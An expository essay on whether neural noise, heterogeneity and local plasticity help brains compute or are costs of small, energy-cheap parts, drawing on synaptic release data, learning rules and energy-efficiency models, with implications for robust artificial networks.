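# Whether the brain's noise and irregularity help it compute, and what that means for robust artificial learners

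## What is noisy, uneven and decentralised in a brain

Neural noise is random variation in a nervous system's signals that carries no information about what they represent. Every brain has it because brains run on small numbers of molecules that move randomly at body temperature. Neurons of the same kind also differ from one another in lasting ways, which neuroscientists call heterogeneity. Plasticity, the change in strength of connections between neurons, is the main physical basis of learning. It follows rules that operate at each connection separately, with no central controller setting the strengths.

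A digital computer has almost none of the brain's noise, unevenness or decentralisation, and artificial neural networks, which are programs loosely modelled on the brain, share the computer's regularity. Some researchers think that brains compute well because of their irregularities. Others see the irregularities as a drawback of small parts that use little energy, and still others doubt that most of what looks like noise is noise. The debate matters to engineers deciding whether to build any of these traits into artificial learners to help them cope with strange inputs and broken parts.

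### Neurons, spikes and synapses

A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, cells that signal to one another with brief electrical pulses called spikes. Input from other neurons raises or lowers the voltage across a neuron's outer membrane. If the voltage rises past a threshold, protein pores called ion channels open in a chain reaction and let charged atoms rush through the membrane, and the voltage shoots up and falls back within a millisecond or two. Spikes are all or nothing, so input just short of the threshold produces no spike, and input far beyond it produces a spike of roughly the usual size.

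The spike runs down the axon, the neuron's output fibre, to its synapses, the junctions with other neurons. There it lets calcium into the end of the axon, which makes vesicles, tiny packets of a chemical transmitter, fuse with the membrane and release their contents. The transmitter crosses the gap and opens ion channels on the receiving neuron, usually on a dendrite, one of the branches that collect its input. This slightly changes the receiving neuron's voltage. Physiologists write the average strength of a synapse as N × p × q, where N is the number of sites that can release a vesicle, p is the probability that a site does so when a spike arrives, and q is the response to one vesicle. Most of the noise in a brain comes from the randomness of vesicle release, which p describes.

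### Where the randomness comes from

Dürst, Wiegert and colleagues (2022), in *Vesicular release probability sets the strength of individual Schaffer collateral synapses*, measured how often a spike releases transmitter at individual synapses. They put a fluorescent transmitter sensor into single neurons in slices of rat hippocampus and made each neuron fire one spike at a time. With calcium near its natural concentration, a spike released transmitter on 26 per cent of trials, averaged over 27 synapses. At four times that concentration, the figure was 87 per cent. Failures at neighbouring synapses on the same axon did not coincide, which suggests that they happened by chance at each synapse, not because spikes never arrived.

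If a synapse releases one vesicle with probability p and otherwise none, and each vesicle produces a response of size q, the average response is pq and the variance is p(1 − p)q². The standard deviation is therefore √((1 − p)/p) times the average. For p = 0.26 this ratio is about 1.7, so the typical fluctuation is larger than the signal. But a neuron adds up many synapses. If their failures are independent, the signal grows in proportion to their number and the noise only with its square root, so a hundred such synapses carrying the same message bring the ratio down to 0.17. *Neural variability, or lack thereof* argues on this basis that synaptic unreliability mostly averages out. The argument holds only if the fluctuations are independent, because averaging does not remove fluctuations that the synapses share.

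The value of p depends on the cell type and on whether the tissue is in a dish or a live animal. *Cortical reliability amid noise and chaos* (Nolte, Reimann and colleagues, 2019) gives about 50 per cent for one kind of connection in slices of cortex and an estimate of about 10 per cent for the same connection in the living brain. Vesicles also occasionally fuse when no spike has arrived, and each holds around two thousand transmitter molecules, though the number varies.

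Ion channels are also noisy, since each one opens and closes at random. In a large cell, these fluctuations average out. In an axon thinner than about 0.3 micrometres, however, a single sodium channel that opens by chance can trigger a spike without any input. Below roughly 0.1 micrometres, such spikes would be so common that the axon would be useless for signalling, and the thinnest axons in nature are about that size. Even so, the cell body generates spikes precisely. When experimenters bypass the synapses and repeatedly inject the same fluctuating current into a neuron, it spikes at the same moments to within a millisecond or less.

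Cortical neurons also receive background input from thousands of synapses, even when nothing relevant to the experiment is happening. This input looks random to someone tracking a single stimulus, and part of it is. The rest consists of other neurons' signals about other things, which count as noise only relative to the experimenter's question. Noise also comes from outside the nervous system. Photons arrive at the eye at random, so a dim scene is noisy before any neuron responds to it.

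Nolte and colleagues tried to rank the internal sources of noise in a simulated block of rat cortex with 31,346 neurons and about 36 million synapses. They restarted the model twice from the same saved state, using different random numbers each time. Within 20 milliseconds, the voltages in the two runs were more than half as far apart as those in two unrelated runs. The runs separated about as fast with random synapses as the only source as they did with all sources switched on, and much more slowly with only random ion channels. The ranking depends on the model's design, because only 1,137 of the neurons had random ion channels. To check it, they injected random current of varying strength, which outweighed the synaptic noise only when it caused voltage swings of more than about a millivolt. *A consensus layer V pyramidal neuron can sustain interpulse-interval coding*, which models a single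 cortical cell, gives the same ranking.

In the simulation, one extra spike in one neuron also changed the later activity of the whole network, even when every random number was kept the same. A system that magnifies tiny disturbances like this is chaotic, so it will magnify any noise from its synapses.

### How much a neuron's response varies

Researchers usually measure a neuron's variability by showing an animal the same stimulus many times and counting the neuron's spikes on each trial. The Fano factor is the variance of these counts divided by their mean. It is zero for a neuron that gives the same count every time, and one for a Poisson process, in which spikes occur at random moments at a fixed average rate. If a neuron has a Fano factor of one and averages ten spikes per trial, its count will typically differ from that average by about three.

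Many cortical neurons sit near that value. *Deciphering neuronal variability across states reveals dynamic sensory encoding* (Akella, Ledochowitsch and colleagues, 2025) analysed recordings from 25 mice that repeatedly watched the same 30-second film clip, and found an average of 1.21 in visual cortex, with a standard deviation of 0.47 between neurons. *Amplification of Trial-to-Trial Response Variability by Neurons in Visual Cortex* found that the cells that send input to visual cortex are much more consistent, so the cortex must add most of the variability itself.

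The Fano factor measures how much a neuron's response varies across repeats of the same stimulus, whether or not noise is the cause. In the simulation by Nolte and colleagues, which had noisy synapses and chaos but no changing outside world, most neurons had Fano factors far below one, so something beyond local noise must account for the higher values in a real animal. The brain's overall state is one candidate. Akella and colleagues found the highest Fano factors when mice were at rest and the lowest when they were active and alert. Zang, Khanal and colleagues (2026) recorded more than 18,000 neurons in 16 regions of the mouse brain for *Age-related changes in behavioural and neural variability in a decision-making task*. They found that variability fell after a stimulus appeared, as earlier studies had found in several species. The fall was smaller in older mice, whose response times were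 also more erratic, but a correlation with age cannot show that one caused the other.

### Unequal cells, local rules

Noise changes from moment to moment, while heterogeneity is a lasting difference between components. At an intermediate calcium level, some of the synapses that Dürst and colleagues studied released transmitter on 17 per cent of trials and others on 99 per cent. Whether a given spike triggers release is noise, and the difference in release probability between synapses is heterogeneity. Ermolyuk, Alder and colleagues (2012), in *Independent Regulation of Basal Neurotransmitter Release Efficacy*, found that release probability varies widely even among synapses on one axon.

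Whole cells differ too. *Correlations in Ion Channel mRNA in Rhythmically Active Neurons* reports up to five-fold differences in the messenger RNA for ion channels between cells of the same type in the crab's stomatogastric ganglion, a small cluster of neurons that drives rhythmic stomach movements. The cells nevertheless behave almost alike. The levels for certain channels rise and fall together from cell to cell, as if one made up for another. Zang and Marder (2023), in *Neuronal morphology enhances robustness to perturbations of channel densities*, point out that many different mixtures of channels produce nearly the same activity, but a mixture picked at random seldom does. Real neurons therefore probably regulate their channels to keep to mixtures that work.

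In other cases, the differences between cells do affect their behaviour. *CA1 pyramidal cells have diverse biophysical properties* describes a wide spread of electrical properties among the pyramidal cells of hippocampal area CA1, which researchers often treat as one type. These properties shift with development, experience and age. It is less clear how much of such a spread is a fixed trait of each cell. In *Flexible Cellular Phenotypes Retain a Shared Type-Level Organization across Response Regimes*, experimenters stimulated the same neurons with several patterns of current. Differences between types held fairly steady, but cells that resembled one another under one pattern often did not under the next, so some of the measured variation depends on the stimulus.

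Learning in the brain is decentralised. A local learning rule changes a connection using only signals available at that connection, sometimes with one broadcast signal added, such as a chemical that indicates reward. In the best-known example, spike-timing-dependent plasticity, a synapse grows stronger or weaker depending on the order in which the sending and receiving neurons fire and the time between their spikes. The receiving neuron's spike reaches the synapse because it also travels backwards, from the cell body into the dendrites.

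That backward signal is itself unreliable. Antic, Milicevic and Lytton (2026), in *Stochasticity in action potential backpropagation*, review recordings in which, in more than a third of the neurons, the spike reached the outermost branches on some trials and died out on others, with no pattern anyone could find. They work through an example. Suppose a synapse releases transmitter with probability 0.2 and the returning spike reaches it half the time. If the events are independent, both happen on one pairing in ten, and the synapse has a chance to learn only then. (The "backpropagation" in their title is this backward travel of spikes. It has nothing to do with the training method of the same name.)

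### The standard artificial network

A unit in an ordinary artificial network multiplies each input by a weight, adds the products and an adjustable offset b, and passes the total through a fixed function f, giving the output f(w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b). The weights differ from unit to unit, but normally every unit in a layer uses the same f. Connections don't drop signals at random, and the same input gives the same output every time, barring tiny rounding errors.

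The training method, backpropagation, computes how a small change to each connection's weight would alter the network's total error. It runs an example through the network, measures the error at the output, and works backwards one layer at a time. Each unit's error signal is the sum of the error signals of the units it feeds, weighted by the connections to them and multiplied by the slope of f. Training then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the error. The change to a connection in an early layer thus depends on all the weights downstream of it, and a biological synapse has no obvious way of getting that information.

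The contrast between brains and artificial learners is real, but people sometimes exaggerate it. Engineers start training from random weights, present the examples in random order, and often add more randomness on purpose. However, they can turn this randomness off, whereas a brain cannot turn off its own noise.

### Robust against what?

Robustness means keeping performance under a particular disturbance, so it matters which one is meant. The input may be corrupted, like a blurred photograph or speech over static. It may be an adversarial example, which someone has altered slightly and deliberately so that the network gets it wrong. The data may be unfamiliar, as when a system trained on one hospital's scans is used on another's. Or the network itself may be damaged, with units or connections that are missing or have drifted from their proper values.

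Robustness to one kind of disturbance is little evidence of robustness to another. The gap is especially wide between corrupted and adversarial input, so a network that tolerates random noise can still fail badly against an adversary. Suppose a unit has 10,000 equally weighted inputs, and each changes by the same small amount. If the changes are in random directions, they mostly cancel, and the sum moves by about 100 times the effect of a single change. If an adversary chooses the directions, the sum moves by 10,000 times that effect.

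### Four things "noise is an asset" can mean

The loosest word in the debate is "asset" (or "benefit", or "feature"), which covers at least four claims.

One claim is that adding noise improves the output of a system whose connections stay fixed. The standard example is stochastic resonance, in which a moderate amount of noise lets a system with a threshold detect a signal it would otherwise miss.

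A different claim is that noise improves what a system learns. The noise may help only during training and be useless or harmful afterwards, so the fair test is to train one copy with noise and one without, then run both with the noise off.

People also call noise an asset when it comes with something valuable, most often low energy use. *Neocortex saves energy by reducing coding precision during food scarcity* reports that when food is short, the cortex uses less energy and represents the world less precisely. The animal benefits from the energy saving, not from the imprecision.

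The weakest claim is that the system has merely adapted to its noise. For example, a neuron whose threshold has adjusted to constant background input may fall silent when that input stops. This shows only that the threshold was set with the input present, not that the input helps the neuron compute.

Removing the noise lowers performance both in this last case and when the noise truly helps, so we can only distinguish the two after the system has had time to readjust. If it then performs as well as before, or better, it had only adapted to the noise.

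So every claim of benefit needs a stated comparison, and many lack one. Antic and colleagues offer a thought experiment in which two groups of neurons compete to settle what an animal sees. If signals are perfectly reliable, both groups are driven so hard that they end up equally active. If signals get through only some of the time, a small difference between the groups shows. But the reliable network fails because its neurons are saturated, and weakening all its connections by the same factor might restore the difference without any randomness. The example therefore leaves open whether an unreliable network would do better than a well-tuned reliable one.

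Claims about heterogeneity need the same care. A mixed population of neurons may outperform a uniform one whose cells all have the average value of a property, yet perform worse than a uniform one whose cells all have the best value. Where the claimed benefit is energy efficiency, the systems being compared should be allowed the same amount of energy. Otherwise, the comparison only shows that a system with more energy does better.

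## The view that these irregularities are why brains compute well

The broadest claim of benefit comes from Feng and Du, two signal-processing engineers at Xidian University in Xi'an, China. In *Learning Principles for Overcoming Non-ideal Factors in Brain* (January 2026), they write that the brain's computational power emerges "not despite but because of" traits that engineers normally try to remove, though their title still presents those traits as something to overcome. Their March paper, *Brain Learning Principles Utilizing Non-Ideal Factors in Neural Circuits* (2026), presents them in its title as something to use, and in it Feng and Du call them "evolutionary design principles".

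They list six: noise, heterogeneity, structural irregularities, decentralised plasticity, systematic errors and chaotic dynamics. Structural irregularities are departures from a regular layout, such as wiring that differs between brains and between the two halves of one brain. A systematic error is in the same direction every time, like that of a clock that always runs slow, so averaging does not remove it.

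Feng and Du credit these factors with several benefits. Noise helps neurons detect weak signals. A varied population of cells is less likely to fail all at once. Few neurons are active at any moment and many synapses stay silent, which they say makes the brain less likely to overfit to chance details of its experience. Chemical signals such as dopamine guide learning without backpropagation. They want engineers to build chips and learning systems that work the same way.

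They use "heterogeneity" more broadly than usual. Their main examples include the pyramidal cells of the cortex, which combine thousands of inputs, and the granule cells of the cerebellum, which they describe as built for speed. But these are different kinds of cell with different jobs, and a computer chip has that sort of variety too, since its memory cells differ from its arithmetic circuits. The contested claim is that differences among cells of the same kind help the brain compute, and examples of specialisation are not evidence for or against it.

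### Four learning principles

Feng and Du base their thesis on four principles of learning. In correlation-driven plasticity, a synapse keeps or reverses a random change in its strength depending on whether reward or punishment followed. Homeostatic balancing keeps this process stable by weakening the incoming synapses of overactive neurons and strengthening those of quiet ones. In noise-enabled exploration, random fluctuations stop a network from getting stuck in one pattern of activity, and Feng and Du also attribute creativity to these fluctuations. The fourth principle, "constructive non-idealities," covers direct uses of imperfection, chiefly stochastic resonance.

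Correlation-driven plasticity is where noise has the most definite job, and Feng and Du write it as an equation. Suppose that random transmitter release shifts the effective strength w of a synapse by a small amount ξ. Let J measure how well things are going for the animal, and let δ be the latest change in J, which the brain broadcasts to all synapses through a chemical such as dopamine. The synapse then changes by

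Δw = μξδ,

where μ is a small constant. If things improved, the synapse moves further in the direction of its random shift. If they got worse, it moves the other way.

A short calculation shows why this can work. When the shifts are small, δ is roughly the sum of gₖξₖ over all synapses, where gₖ is the effect on J of a unit change in synapse k. Multiplying this sum by the shift ξᵢ of one synapse and averaging over many trials leaves only gᵢσ², where σ² is the variance of the shifts, because the shifts of different synapses are independent and average zero. So each synapse moves, on average, in the direction that raises J, and it moves further the more it affects J. Backpropagation computes gᵢ exactly, but it needs the strengths of all the connections downstream, whereas here a synapse needs only its own shift and one broadcast number.

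With no noise, σ² is zero and this kind of learning stops, so a brain that learned this way would depend on its noise. This supports the thesis, but only conditionally, because a brain without noise might learn by some other rule. Individual updates also scatter widely around the average, since δ reflects the random shifts of every other synapse as well. And the calculation assumes small shifts, but the release noise at a typical synapse is larger than its average signal. One synapse among thousands may still have a small effect on J, but the combined effect of all their fluctuations may not be small.

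The idea of learning from random perturbations is decades older than Feng and Du's work, and some of their additions to it look mistaken. One addition combines the rule with spike-timing-dependent plasticity and reverses the rule's sign whenever the receiving neuron fires before the sending one. Because δ already reflects whether the shift helped, reversing the sign would push those synapses, on average, towards a lower J.

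Their numbers are a bigger problem. For a 2021 model that supposedly reproduced the reaching movements of primates, they cite a 2007 paper about a salamander robot. For a 2022 estimate of the energy cost of dopamine-guided learning, they cite a 2003 paper. For a comparison of how well two kinds of network survive the loss of neurons, they cite a 2009 simulation of how lesions disturb the brain's resting activity, which did not compare learning rules. They also give one identifier to three different papers. The thesis can still be judged on its reasoning, but these figures don't support it.

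### More careful versions

Mark McDonnell and Lawrence Ward took a narrower position in *The benefits of noise in neural systems* (2011). They used "stochastic facilitation" for any case in which noise improves the way a nonlinear system processes information, with stochastic resonance as the best-known example. If a system's output is proportional to its input, noise in the input passes straight through and can only obscure the signal, which is why stochastic resonance needs a threshold. McDonnell and Ward thought that theorists and experimenters had not yet reconciled their results, and they asked for experiments based on explicit models of what the neurons compute.

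In *Noise as a Resource for Computation and Learning in Networks of Spiking Neurons* (2014), the computer scientist Wolfgang Maass argued that noise lets a network represent uncertainty by sampling, which means spending time on each possible interpretation in proportion to its probability. Suppose a rustle in the grass is wind with probability 0.7 and a snake with probability 0.3. A network without noise may settle on wind and stay there. A noisy one with suitable connections can switch between the two, spending 70 per cent of its time on wind and 30 per cent on snake, and other circuits can estimate the probabilities from those shares. Noise can also help with puzzles that have many constraints, by moving the network out of arrangements that satisfy most of them but not all.

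Either claim could be wrong about real brains, but both are testable because each names the computation that noise is meant to help. Feng and Du's thesis covers everything from detecting faint sounds to dreaming, and it is hard to say what result would count against it.

### The argument from evolution

Feng and Du argue that the brain's irregularities exist because they help, and they give three reasons why natural selection would have favoured them. Redundancy makes brains robust, so losing a few neurons is like losing a few pixels from a photograph. Specialised cell types make brains flexible. Averaging over many neurons filters out random fluctuations, which Feng and Du say makes brains adaptable.

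The last reason works against them, because averaging removes noise, and an animal that has to average would, other things being equal, do better with quieter neurons. Redundancy is also a weak reason, because a large population of identical neurons also degrades gradually when a few die. Variety adds protection only against a threat that would kill every cell of one kind.

A better evolutionary argument is that the cortex still uses unreliable synapses even though animals can build reliable ones. The calyx of Held, a giant synapse in the part of the brainstem that processes sound, transmits spikes very reliably even at high rates. At the junction between nerve and muscle, a single spike normally releases several times as much transmitter as the muscle fibre needs. Physics therefore does not force the cortex to use unreliable synapses. Natural selection has had hundreds of millions of years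 to replace them and has not done so, so their unreliability probably does some good.

A calyx of Held is reliable because it has hundreds of release sites, although each often fails. If it had 500 sites and each released a vesicle with probability 0.1, a spike would release 50 vesicles on average, with a standard deviation of about seven, and the chance of releasing none would be negligible. The synapses that Dürst and colleagues measured in the hippocampus released transmitter about a quarter of the time. If each of those had one site, a synapse would need 16 such sites to respond to 99 per cent of spikes. So a synapse can be reliable if it can take up a lot of room, but a cortical neuron has to fit in thousands of synapses, and each vesicle requires energy.

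Some of the small synapses that Dürst and colleagues studied hardly ever failed at an intermediate calcium level, which is better evidence than the calyx that small synapses don't have to be unreliable. But a synapse that releases a vesicle at nearly every spike runs short of vesicles during a rapid burst.

A trait can persist without being useful, even if nothing makes it unavoidable. Blood is red because haemoglobin contains iron, not because the colour helped animals leave more offspring. Evolution might likewise have favoured small synapses because they let a neuron have many connections, with unreliable release as a by-product. Selection against unreliable release may also have been weak, because independent failures mostly average out across a neuron's many synapses. If it did little harm, its persistence for hundreds of millions of years is weak evidence that it is useful.

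Defenders of the noise-as-asset view can reply that animals regulate release probability, and that organisms do not usually regulate a by-product. Animals do regulate it, over a range that Feng and Du give as below 0.1 to nearly 1, depending on the type of synapse, its recent activity and the chemical state of the brain. A synapse's release probability must therefore matter to the animal. But it also sets the synapse's average strength and determines how the synapse responds to a run of spikes, since a synapse with a low release probability tends to strengthen over the first few spikes and one with a high probability tends to weaken. Selection could have shaped the regulation for either of these effects, with the noise as a by-product.

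To separate the noise from the rest, one would have to look for changes in noise at a constant average strength. Take a synapse with one release site and consider three settings with the same average response pq = 0.5:

| Release probability p | Response per vesicle q | Average response | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.87 |

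If synapses moved down this table when an animal needed to explore and back up when it did not, that would be strong evidence that evolution had favoured the noise itself. A finding that p changes would not be strong evidence without a report of what happens to q.

Biology has clearer cases of regulated randomness outside the brain. *Life's secret weapon against the uncertainty of the world*, by the science journalist Conor Feehly, describes experiments in which the evolutionary biologist Michael Barnett moved lineages of bacteria back and forth between two environments. The bacteria came to read certain genes more often after a change of environment, which makes mutations in those genes more likely. Similarly, when immune cells lack an antibody that fits an invader, they relax DNA repair in the stretch that encodes the antibody's variable part, and mutations there build up quickly. David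 Krakauer, the president of the Santa Fe Institute, told Feehly that exploration and discovery need noise.

The immune case is convincing because the extra mutations happen in one place and at one time, and because the cells whose antibodies fit then multiply. Synaptic failures, by contrast, occur at most cortical synapses, whether or not the animal has anything to learn. Feng and Du's learning rule would at least supply the selection step, with dopamine in place of antibody fit. If experiments showed that the brain also turns its synaptic noise up and down as learning requires, the comparison with immune cells would be good.

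### Chaos and systematic error

Feng and Du offer the least support for their claims about chaos and systematic error. They say both encourage "degenerate representations", meaning different states or structures that do the same job, and help the brain switch flexibly between mental states.

Small differences in a chaotic network's activity grow roughly exponentially. If a difference doubles every five milliseconds, it is about a thousand times larger after fifty. Such a network produces endlessly varied activity by itself, which might help an animal explore. But the effect of a stimulus soon becomes impossible to tell apart from the effect of a stray spike, so the network cannot retain information about past stimuli for long.

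Chaos also weakens the argument that noise evolved because it is useful. If the cortex is as chaotic as the simulation by Nolte and colleagues suggests, it already has plenty of variety, so unreliable synapses would have had less of a selective advantage as a source of it. Feng and Du credit both chaos and noise with keeping the brain flexible and do not separate their contributions.

The better-developed theory concerns the border between order and chaos, where activity in a network neither dies out nor runs away. According to the critical brain hypothesis, a network near this border holds traces of past inputs longest and transmits information best. Ikeda, Akita and Takahashi (2025), in *Emergent functions of noise-driven spontaneous activity*, propose that noise keeps a brain near the border. They simulated 100 neurons, 80 excitatory and 20 inhibitory, whose connections all began at zero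 strength. Each neuron's resting voltage was 20 millivolts below threshold, but it still fired at random about 0.4 times a second, and spike-timing-dependent plasticity gradually built connections from this activity.

They then stimulated the network with four patterns, 900 times each, once a second for an hour. This strengthened the connections involved and pushed the network away from the border. When they left it to run on its own noise, it returned to its starting point within two hours. It also retained information longer than before, as measured by how long after a stimulus a decoder could identify the pattern from the spikes. Eight cultures of rat cortical neurons, grown on chips covered with electrodes, showed the same disruption, recovery and longer memory.

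This is a specific and plausible role for noise, but the comparison is incomplete. Without noise, the simulated neurons would never have fired, and a silent network cannot restore its own balance. The result shows that ongoing activity restores the balance and that noise is one way to produce that activity. Another steady source of varied input might work as well. In the cultures, the researchers could observe spontaneous activity but could not remove the noise behind it while keeping the activity. The results also do not favour chaos, since in this theory a network computes worse once its activity becomes runaway.

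One of Feng and Du's own examples is evidence against the view that systematic error helps the brain compute. When the head turns, a reflex moves the eyes in the opposite direction to keep the image steady. Because signals take time to travel, the brain has to predict the head's motion and start the eye movement early. Feng and Du explain that if the brain's estimate of the delay is wrong, vision blurs. Degeneracy does not support the view either. The interchangeable mixtures of ion channels that Zang and Marder describe explain how neurons tolerate errors in their parts, but not how neurons could benefit from them.

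A better defence comes from statistics, where an estimate with a consistent bias can be more accurate overall than one without. Suppose the distances to an animal's prey vary around an average of 10 metres with a variance of 4, and the eye measures each distance with noise that also has a variance of 4. If the animal uses each measurement unchanged, its average squared error is 4. If it moves each estimate halfway towards 10, it will consistently judge far prey too near and near prey too far, but its average squared error falls to 2. The bias helps only because the measurement is noisy and the estimate moves towards the typical distance. With a perfect measurement, the same bias would raise the average squared error from 0 to 1.

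## The view that noise is the price of small and cheap parts

Many neuroscientists think that a brain would compute better without its noise, and that it stays noisy because quieter parts would take up more room and use more energy. Space in the skull and food are both limited, so on this view natural selection has favoured many noisy connections over a few reliable ones.

### What it costs to halve the noise

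If N parts carry the same message and their errors are independent, the noise relative to the signal falls as 1/√N, so halving it takes four times as many parts. A hundred synapses like those that Dürst and colleagues measured have a relative noise of about 0.17. Reducing it to 0.085 takes 400 synapses, and reducing it to 0.017 takes 10,000, roughly as many as a large cortical neuron has.

In *Channel noise in neurons*, White, Rubinstein and Kay derive the relative noise of the current through N ion channels, each open with probability p, as √((1 − p)/(Np)), the same formula as for N release sites. *Homeostatic regulation of neuronal function* notes that a neuron needs four times as many channels to double its signal-to-noise ratio, and also more of the pumps that use energy to push ions back across the membrane.

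Information theory strengthens the case. A channel with bell-curve noise carries at most ½ log₂(1 + R) bits per use, where R is the signal's power divided by the noise's power, and one bit is enough to answer a question with two equally likely answers. Suppose an animal has 100 parts, each with R = 1. If all of them carry the same message, their combined R is 100 and the animal gets about 3.3 bits. If each carries a different message, it gets half a bit from each, or 50 bits. Many noisy channels can therefore carry more than one quiet channel, as long as there are enough different messages to send and the receiving neurons can use them.

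### How thin an axon can be

Noise limits how finely an animal can divide its tissue, as axons show. For a given length, an axon's volume grows with the square of its diameter, so four axons of half the diameter fit into the space of one. But a thinner axon has fewer ion channels, so their random opening and closing averages out less. It also has a higher electrical resistance, so the current through a single open channel changes the voltage more. By the standard equations for a long cable, halving the diameter almost triples that change.

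In 2005, Aldo Faisal, John White and Simon Laughlin worked out the resulting limit on how thin an axon can be by simulating the random opening and closing of individual channels. *Axon size matters*, a short account of their study, explains that the rate of spontaneous spikes rises exponentially as an axon gets thinner. *Diameters of axon above which spontaneous action potentials begin to appear*, an entry in the BioNumbers database of biological measurements, gives their critical diameters as 0.15 micrometres for the axon of a mammalian pyramidal cell and 0.2 for that of a squid. Because the two values are similar, the researchers inferred that the limit depends little on the details of the channels. *Stochastic Simulations on the Reliability of Action Potential Propagation in Thin Axons* reports that axons thicker than 0.5 micrometres conduct spikes reliably.

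The thinnest real axons are about as thin as the minimum that simulations predict. We would expect this if selection favored thinner axons to save space and channel noise was harmful, so it is good evidence for the view that noise is a harmful side effect of small parts. But this evidence concerns channel noise, and most of the brain's noise comes from synapses.

A similar limit may apply to whole cells. In the simulations of *The effect of cell size and channel density on neuronal information encoding*, compartments less than 5 micrometres across fired spontaneously more than ten times a second. Each spike used little energy, but the spontaneous ones reduced the information the cell could carry. The smallest compartments also lacked room for the mitochondria needed to power them.

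### Why a synapse might ignore most spikes

William Levy and Robert Baxter argued in 2002 that synaptic failures waste less than they appear to, even though the sending neuron has already spent energy on the spike, because the receiving neuron gets far more information than it can pass on. Rusakov, Savtchenko and Latham (2020), in *Noisy Synaptic Conductance*, put the ratio at about a thousand to one, since a neuron has about a thousand inputs and a single output. Losing some of the input therefore does little harm, and the sending neuron saves energy on every vesicle it doesn't release.

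A simplified version of Levy and Baxter's calculation shows how many failures would be best. Divide time into short steps, and let every neuron fire in a given step with probability a. The receiving neuron counts the vesicles that its inputs release. This count varies partly because different numbers of inputs fire and partly because releases fail at random, with probability f. If firing is rare, the total variance is about 1/f times the part due to failures, so the count carries about ½ log₂(1/f) bits about how many inputs fired. The neuron's own output, a spike or no spike, carries at most

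H(a) = −a log₂ a − (1 − a) log₂(1 − a)

bits per step. Any input information beyond that is wasted, so the best failure rate is the one that makes the two amounts equal, which is f ≈ 4^(−H(a)). The number of inputs drops out.

For neurons that fire four times a second and steps of 10 milliseconds, a is 0.04 and H(a) is 0.24. The formula then gives a release probability of 29 per cent, close to the 26 per cent that Dürst and colleagues measured in the hippocampus. But the modeller chooses the length of the step, and with steps of 2.5 milliseconds the formula gives only 11 per cent for the same neurons. Rusakov and colleagues report that for reasonable firing rates the best release probabilities lie between 20 and 80 per cent, the range that experimenters find at central synapses. This agreement is only a weak test because the range is so wide.

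Harris, Jolivet and Attwell's 2012 review, *Synaptic energy use and supply*, considers an axon that contacts the same neuron at several release sites. With a single site, release failures bring no useful saving in vesicles. In the review's example, which BioNumbers' *Information speed arriving at- and transmitted from- synapse* quotes, an axon that fires four times a second delivers 32 bits a second, and a site with a release probability of 0.25 passes on 6.8 of them. It therefore transmits 21 per cent of the information while using 25 per cent of the vesicles that a perfectly reliable site would use.

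With ten sites, one vesicle is enough to signal a spike. If every site always releases, each spike uses ten vesicles, nine of them redundant, and all 32 bits get through. If each site releases with probability 0.1, each spike uses one vesicle on average, and the same calculation gives about 19 bits, or 59 per cent of the information for a tenth of the vesicles. So the more sites a connection has, the lower its best release probability. Real connections follow this pattern, according to the measurements in BioNumbers' *Probability of release of vesicle at synapse*. The last two columns below follow from the first two if the sites act independently.

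| Release sites | Measured release probability per site | Average vesicles per spike | Chance that at least one site releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 0.25 to 0.4 | 1 to 1.6 | 0.68 to 0.87 |
| 10 | about 0.1 | 1 | 0.65 |

All these connections use about one vesicle per spike. A connection with ten sites could transmit almost every spike, but it fails to transmit a third of them, and saving energy is the obvious explanation. The model explains single sites less well, because they should never fail if the aim is to get the most information from each vesicle.

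Bursts may account for some of those failures. When two spikes arrive in quick succession, the second adds little information, so Rusakov and colleagues reason that it is more efficient to release transmitter on only one of them and double the response. *Enhancement of information transmission efficiency by synaptic failures* (2004) likewise found that the information per vesicle can rise with the failure rate.

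Not everyone agrees that unreliable release saves energy. *High-Probability Neurotransmitter Release Sites Represent an Energy-Efficient Design* compared two kinds of nerve terminal. Those with a release probability of 0.33 per site released 0.13 transmitter molecules for each molecule of ATP, the cell's fuel, against 0.06 for those with a probability of 0.11. An accompanying model put the most efficient probability at about 0.76. *Effects of Metabolic Energy on Synaptic Transmission and Dendritic Integration* argues that these calculations leave out the receiving cell, which uses far more energy than the terminal. They also measure transmitter rather than information, so ten vesicles that signal the same spike count as much as ten that signal different spikes. That measure suits a terminal that has to release a lot of transmitter, but not one that has to send a message.

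### Reliability where it matters most

If reliability costs energy, an efficient brain should not spread it evenly. Malkin, O'Donnell and colleagues (2024), in *Signatures of Bayesian inference emerge from energy-efficient synapses*, trained artificial networks to recognise handwritten digits while charging them for reliability. Each connection i had an average strength μᵢ and a noise level σᵢ, and the network drew the actual strength at random from a bell curve with that average and spread. Training adjusted both numbers to minimise

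task error + λ Σ|μᵢ| + c Σ σᵢ^(−ρ).

The middle term penalizes strong connections and the last penalizes precise ones. The exponent ρ depends on which biological process uses the most energy. If that process is moving vesicles to their release sites, ρ is 2, and halving the noise takes four times as much energy, as in the square-root law. Halving the noise multiplies the energy by about 2.5 if the main use is the protein scaffold that holds the vesicles, 1.6 if it is their membranes, and 1.4 if it is pumping out the calcium that triggers release. Malkin and colleagues did not know which process dominates, so they tried each in turn.

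Raising c made the networks noisier and less accurate. At any given average noise level, networks that could set the noise of each connection separately were considerably more accurate than networks with the same noise in every connection, because they made their important connections precise and left the others noisy.

A little calculus shows why. Call a connection important if a small error in its strength does a lot of damage, and measure this by h, so that noise of size σ adds about ½hσ² to the task error. Adding the cost cσ^(−ρ) and minimising the total gives

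σ = (cρ/h)^(1/(ρ + 2)).

With ρ = 2, a connection that is sixteen times as important as another should have half as much noise, and with ρ = ½ about a third as much. The best σ falls towards zero as c does, so these networks tolerate noise only because precision takes resources.

This pattern looks much like one that other researchers explain in a quite different way. Aitchison and colleagues proposed in 2021 that each synapse tracks how uncertain it is about its own best strength. *Bayesian continual learning and forgetting in neural networks* sets out their rule. A synapse has an estimated best strength μ and an uncertainty σ², and when an input x and a feedback signal f arrive, they change by

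Δμ = −(σ²/σ_δ²) x f − (μ − μ_prior)/τ

Δσ² = −(σ⁴/σ_δ²) x² − (2/τ)(σ² − σ²_prior),

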